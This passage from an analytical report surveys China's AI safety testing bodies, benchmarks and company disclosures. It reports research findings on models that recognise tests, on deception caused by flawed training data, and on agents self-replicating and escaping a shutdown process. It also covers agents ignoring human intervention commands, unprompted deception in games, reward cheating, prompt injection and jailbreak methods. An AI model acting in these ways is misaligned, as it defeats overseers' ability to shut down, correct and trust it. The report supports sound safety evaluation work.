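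Concordia noted in the spring that the categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. Frontier safety is the hardest part to test. TC260 warns in its latest framework that a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, in which case a good score for honesty is weak evidence that the model is honest. CAICT's frontier results will be hard to rely on until it shows how it deals with this.

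CAICT can do some technical research beyond running a fixed list of questions. During the OpenClaw episode, its researchers worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University to disclose a vulnerability in the agent and publish a fix. However, finding a software flaw takes different skills from detecting deception by a model.

### A second benchmark under the same ministry

Another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, runs the state-led benchmark begun in July 2026. It published a notice on 13 July inviting companies and experts to help, with applications due the next day. The short deadline suggests that the centre already had some partners in mind. Its director is Jiang Mingtao, according to a headline in National Business Daily on 24 July.

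Chen, who reported on the notice for the South China Morning Post, lists six things that the benchmark will measure:

- content safety
- value alignment, or how well a model's output fits the values it is supposed to follow
- robustness, or how well it copes with unusual or hostile input
- fairness
- privacy protection
- trustworthiness

The plan covers 31 risks in five categories. The centre wants to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated "fuzzing", in which a program sends a model many odd or malformed inputs to find ones that make it fail. The tests will also cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

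The centre justified the project by arguing that current frameworks can't meet complex safety needs and that industry needs a standard test platform to help it comply with the rules. The most obvious current framework is CAICT's benchmark, whose second version was only five months old. The project overlaps a good deal with that benchmark, since CAICT already tests for harmful content, hallucinations and resistance to attacks.

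None of the six headings refers to frontier risks as explicitly as the list in Benchmark 2.0. Some of the 31 risks may concern deception or loss of control, but this is unconfirmed. Going by the public description, CAICT's benchmark is meant to cover more, while the new one is aimed more at helping companies meet existing requirements.

It is unclear whether MIIT wants both. Competition could be useful if it led the two centres to check each other's results, because CAICT's anonymous scores have no outside check. It could also let companies choose whichever test is easier to pass. Companies can decline a test they dislike unless MIIT or CAC makes it compulsory. It is unconfirmed whether the centre has tested any models with its benchmark.

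### CNCERT, the police institute and the state evaluation centre

Three other state bodies bring security expertise to AI testing. Each supplies a vice-chair of WG9, but they publish much less about AI models than CAICT does. It is unconfirmed who heads them in 2026.

CNCERT deals with threats to systems that people already use. Its March warning about OpenClaw covered hidden instructions in web pages, malicious plugins, known software flaws and cases where the agent misunderstands its user. It has since written separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. CNCERT can warn people about a dangerous product after it spreads, which complements CAICT's tests but doesn't produce comparable scores.

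The Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped build DSPSafeBench, a benchmark it published in December 2024 with SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks AI models. The benchmark includes prompts that measure how well a model resists jailbreaks. Ding noted in his 2025 review that it was separate from SuperCLUE's older safety benchmark. It is unconfirmed whether the institute still updates DSPSafeBench.

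The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center is the least visible of the three. Whether it tests AI models, which ones, and what it has found are all unconfirmed, although its name suggests that it should be central to any state testing of AI. Hou Yuanwei, its WG9 vice-chair, is the only person there with a currently known connection to AI safety.

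## Who tests for the most serious risks: research laboratories, universities and companies

Shanghai AI Lab has published China's most detailed tests for frontier risks. CAICT has no confirmed results in this area. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and chief scientist, also chairs WG9.

In July 2026, Zhou told The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that pursuing both safety and development is like mountain climbing, because climbers need firm footing at every step but also have to keep moving. People used to treat the two as a tug-of-war, Zhou said. Zhou also distinguished two kinds of risk. The first comes from AI as a tool, which can attack computer networks or repair them. The second is that AI may become a thinking agent in its own right, which Zhou compared to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people once it has grown.

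That is a fairly frank description of loss of control from someone whose laboratory builds large models. Hardly anyone would deny that developers should be careful, but it is harder to say what should make them stop. The place to look for an answer is the framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI.

### The framework and its red lines

The two organisations published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and a second version in July 2026. It has six stages, from identifying a risk to governing it, and the thresholds matter most for testing. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, while a yellow line is an early warning. Developers use both to place a model in one of three zones:

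- **Green:** release the model with standard precautions and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** add stronger safeguards and release it only under control.
- **Red:** suspend development or release.

The second version has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

The laboratory published its first tests under the framework at the same time as the framework itself. AI Frontiers noted that the tests resembled British and American ones in subject and method, and that the laboratory had used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. This should make it easier for foreign testers to repeat the work.

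The framework works less well for open-weight models, which matters a great deal in China because many leading developers there release them. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, change them and run the result privately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the yellow zone relies on identity checks, input and output filters, and oversight of where people use the model. A developer loses all three once the weights are public. Safety training remains, but an attacker can often remove it with a little further training.

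Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get a model to do after modifying it. An open-weight model would qualify for the green zone only if the risk from maliciously altered versions were also acceptable. This is much more demanding than asking the original model dangerous questions and counting refusals. It is also the right test, because a developer cannot recall the weights if the first assessment is wrong.

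### Who leads Shanghai AI Lab's tests

Job titles may be a poor guide to who leads testing at this laboratory. Zhou told The Paper that rank and the power to lead a team can be separate there, and described a doctoral student whose team had grown larger than those of senior researchers. Zhou was talking about the laboratory in general, but the remark is a good reason to look first at who wrote the test reports.

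The latest confirmed edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is dated 15 February 2026. According to Zhou's staff page at Tsinghua, the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI produced the 2025 edition (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title.

| Person | Part in the tests |
|---|---|
| Liu Dongrui, Yu Yi and Zhang Jie | Co-leads of the February 2026 report |
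| Shao Jing | Corresponding author in 2026; also credited on the 2025 edition |
| Hu Xia | Corresponding author in 2026 |
| Lu Chaochao | Author of both editions |
| Head of the Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI | Not confirmed |

Shao is probably the best person to ask about the whole programme, and the three co-leads about a particular experiment. Zhou is also an author of both editions, but directors often sign their laboratories' papers, so this doesn't show how much of the testing Zhou directs.

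### What the laboratory found

The 2025 edition covered seven risks and put every recent frontier model it tested in the green or yellow zone. For the 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues selected 13 models available by the end of January, eight Chinese and five American. They updated five of the seven risks.

| Risk | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking puzzles, plus 32 simulated environments for autonomous attacks | On the puzzles, models solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning |
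| Persuasion | Ten models tried to change other models' opinions | Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations; extra training cut the shifts in opinion by up to 62% |
| Deception | Training on data that contained some flawed examples | Flaws in 1–5% of the data were enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Agents built up their own memories and tools | Most learned unsafe shortcuts, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection |
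| Self-replication | Agents ran on servers where an automatic process kept shutting down their copies | Most made new copies, but few moved to a safe place |

The deception result has the clearest practical lesson. A company that adapts a model with its own data could accidentally make it less honest, and might not notice if it tested the model only on the subject of that data. The hacking result is the most dated. It describes a limit of models from early 2026 or before, which may not apply to current ones.

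Liu and colleagues ran the self-replication test on 21 model configurations, most much older than the 13 models above. Eighteen launched a new copy at least once. Only seven completed the "escape", which meant setting up a separate service that the shutdown process would not affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model from early 2025, escaped in 70% of attempts with its extended reasoning switched off. Qwen-2.5-72B made copies in 80% of attempts but never escaped, because it kept adding them to the service that was being shut down.

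These figures are less alarming than they sound because the agent had been told to keep its service available and to take "appropriate measures" if the number of copies fell. Making another copy was therefore close to following instructions. The test is good evidence that some models could replicate themselves without help, but weak evidence that they would do so without such instructions. It is more worrying that Gemini 2.5 Flash went beyond three copies in 80% of attempts, which it had not been asked to do.

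The experiment with OpenClaw agents had a more reassuring but fragile result. Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where some of them rewrote the file that holds their basic instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 on Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 on DeepSeek-V3.2, from 11 to 10 on a larger Qwen3 model and from 1 to 0 on MiniMax-M2.1. Two of the four models therefore improved by only one attack. Moltbook was also an unusually good place to learn about safety, since 38% of its most popular posts discussed safety or attacks. Agents that used a forum full of scams might well not learn the same behavior.

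The 2026 edition did not update the tests for biological and chemical risks or for collusion between agents, so readers asking whether a current Chinese model could help with a weapon will find only 2025 results here.

### Zeng Yi and Beijing-AISI

Zeng Yi, who also works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads Beijing-AISI, according to the 2025 study of CnAISDA by Singer and colleagues. A February 2026 paper lists Zeng at the institute but gives no job title, so Zeng's leadership is unconfirmed for 2026. Accounts differ on when the institute began and who founded it. Its profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gives no founding date or founder, so any founding date is uncertain.

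Beijing-AISI's researchers have built both attacks and defences. One attack overloads a model with a tedious decoding task so that its safeguards fail. A defence called Jailbreak Antidote adjusts about 5% of a model's internal state as it runs, and the researchers tried it on nine models against ten kinds of jailbreak.

The institute's largest test is Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Tong Haibo and Zhao Feifei share first authorship, while Zhao and Zeng are the corresponding authors. Zhao is therefore probably the person to ask about the tests themselves. The benchmark has 20 categories, divided into 94 specific risks:

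- seven "fundamental" categories, which cover harmful content and basic problems with agents, such as cheating to earn a reward
- five "extended" categories, which cover robots, scientific research, social behaviour, the environment, and catastrophic or existential risks
- eight categories for particular sectors, such as healthcare, finance and government

Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, with and without five kinds of jailbreak. Nearly all did well on most of the fundamental categories and on the sector tests. They did much worse on agents' autonomy, science, robots, social behaviour and existential risks. Some agents pursued a goal so persistently that they ignored human intervention commands. In strategic games, models deceived other players without being prompted to.

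Tong and colleagues' explanation is that developers have trained models more to avoid forbidden words and familiar requests than to understand what someone is trying to do. The jailbreak results fit this explanation. Meta's Llama models looked robust when testers asked for harmful content directly, but attacks succeeded at least several times as often when testers disguised their requests. Anthropic's Claude models held up best, with DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT models close behind.

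The one exception to DeepSeek's good position is V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning, which was more vulnerable than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures. Tong and colleagues take this as support for a trade-off between reasoning ability and safety. Comparing one pair of models can't establish that, and DeepSeek may have put less safety work into Speciale.

Tong and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including Shanghai AI Lab's, for concentrating on known dangers. This is a bit unfair to Shanghai AI Lab, which tests for self-replication and deception. The main difference is that ForesightSafety Bench covers far more subjects and ranks models against one another, while the Shanghai framework sets thresholds that should trigger action. A model that ranks as safer than its competitors could still be too dangerous to release.

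### University groups

Xu Wei is the person at Tsinghua most clearly linked to AI safety testing. Xu, deputy director of the university's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, spoke about AI safety benchmarks at a closed meeting that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance described the meeting in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

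Andrew Yao, who directs Xu's institute and in July was still dean of Tsinghua's School of AI, told the same meeting that a Tsinghua team had made progress on benchmarks and on automating frontier tests. He listed the main risks as misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which such lists rarely include. No test results from Xu's group have been confirmed, so Tsinghua's influence is easier to see in meetings than in published scores.

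Research presented at the meeting could also inform standards. Xu Jia, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". The subject is among TC260's priorities for 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether WG9 will use the laboratory's model.

Fudan University in Shanghai is another place to ask, but the head of its leading safety-testing group and the group's latest results are unconfirmed for 2026.

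### What the companies disclose

No large Chinese developer has a confirmed head of safety testing, though ByteDance comes closest. TechNode reported that the company had created a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and it reportedly finds, cleans and generates training data, sets standards and checks quality. The quality checks could include safety tests, but this is not yet confirmed.

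| Company | Closest confirmed name | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Wang Yinglei | Heads the data and safety department, according to TechNode |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Qiao Wenbin, Wang Xiaochen and Zhang Chen | Contributed to the open-weight framework with Concordia AI; job titles unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek | None | Commissioned an outside assessment in 2026 |
| Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Tencent | None | Head of safety testing unconfirmed |

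The companies' published record is thin too. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that these nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the particular model, and only nine had one by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no result for the model itself.

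The 3.6% figure goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, and it gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship model. The companies may also have run tests privately, for CAC's filing or in CAICT's mostly anonymous rounds. The figure therefore measures what outsiders can check, and doesn't show that the other 96% of models went untested. It is harder to excuse the publication of only nine results at launch, because that is when customers need them to decide whether to adopt a new model.

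In October 2025, AI Frontiers similarly found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

There have been some signs of change since. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* observed that DeepSeek did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing V3.2 in December 2025. DeepSeek later paid for an outside evaluation of a newer model, published on 26 November 2026 as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto them, and the two agreed the fee in advance so that it wouldn't depend on the outcome.

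Those are good terms, and other developers could copy them. But if "0813" stands for 13 August, the assessment came out late, more than three months after the model.

Z.AI handled GLM-5.3 more cautiously in August. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI's own staff helped write this account, so it is not independent. The steps are still in the right order for an open-weight model. In October, AI Safety in China reported in a headline that the ability of Kimi, Moonshot's model family, to carry out cyberattacks had also been curbed.

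### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers over time. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Chinese AI* introduced Brian Tse as Concordia's chief executive. Tse was still contributing to its work in November 2026, but who runs the platform day to day is unconfirmed.

The platform gives each model a Risk Index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia published the first results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* (2025). Over the previous year, the highest index recorded had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for GPT and Claude models stayed low in all four areas. This partly agrees with Beijing-AISI's ranking, which a different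 team produced with different tests.

By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the headline of the platform's first-quarter report. Concordia launched version 2.0 at the World AI Conference on 19 July. In the headline of its August update, it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and several models had crossed a key threshold.

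A severalfold rise is far larger than anything in the 2025 results. Some of it may come from the new version of the platform, since harder or different tests can change an index even when the models stay the same. A reader should check whether Concordia rescored the older models with the new tests before citing the rise as a change in the models.

Concordia now also has ties to developers it assesses. It monitors both DeepSeek and Z.AI, while DeepSeek pays it a fee and Z.AI writes guidelines with it. The terms of the DeepSeek contract protect against pressure over a particular result, but Concordia could still be influenced by a wish to stay on good terms with possible clients.
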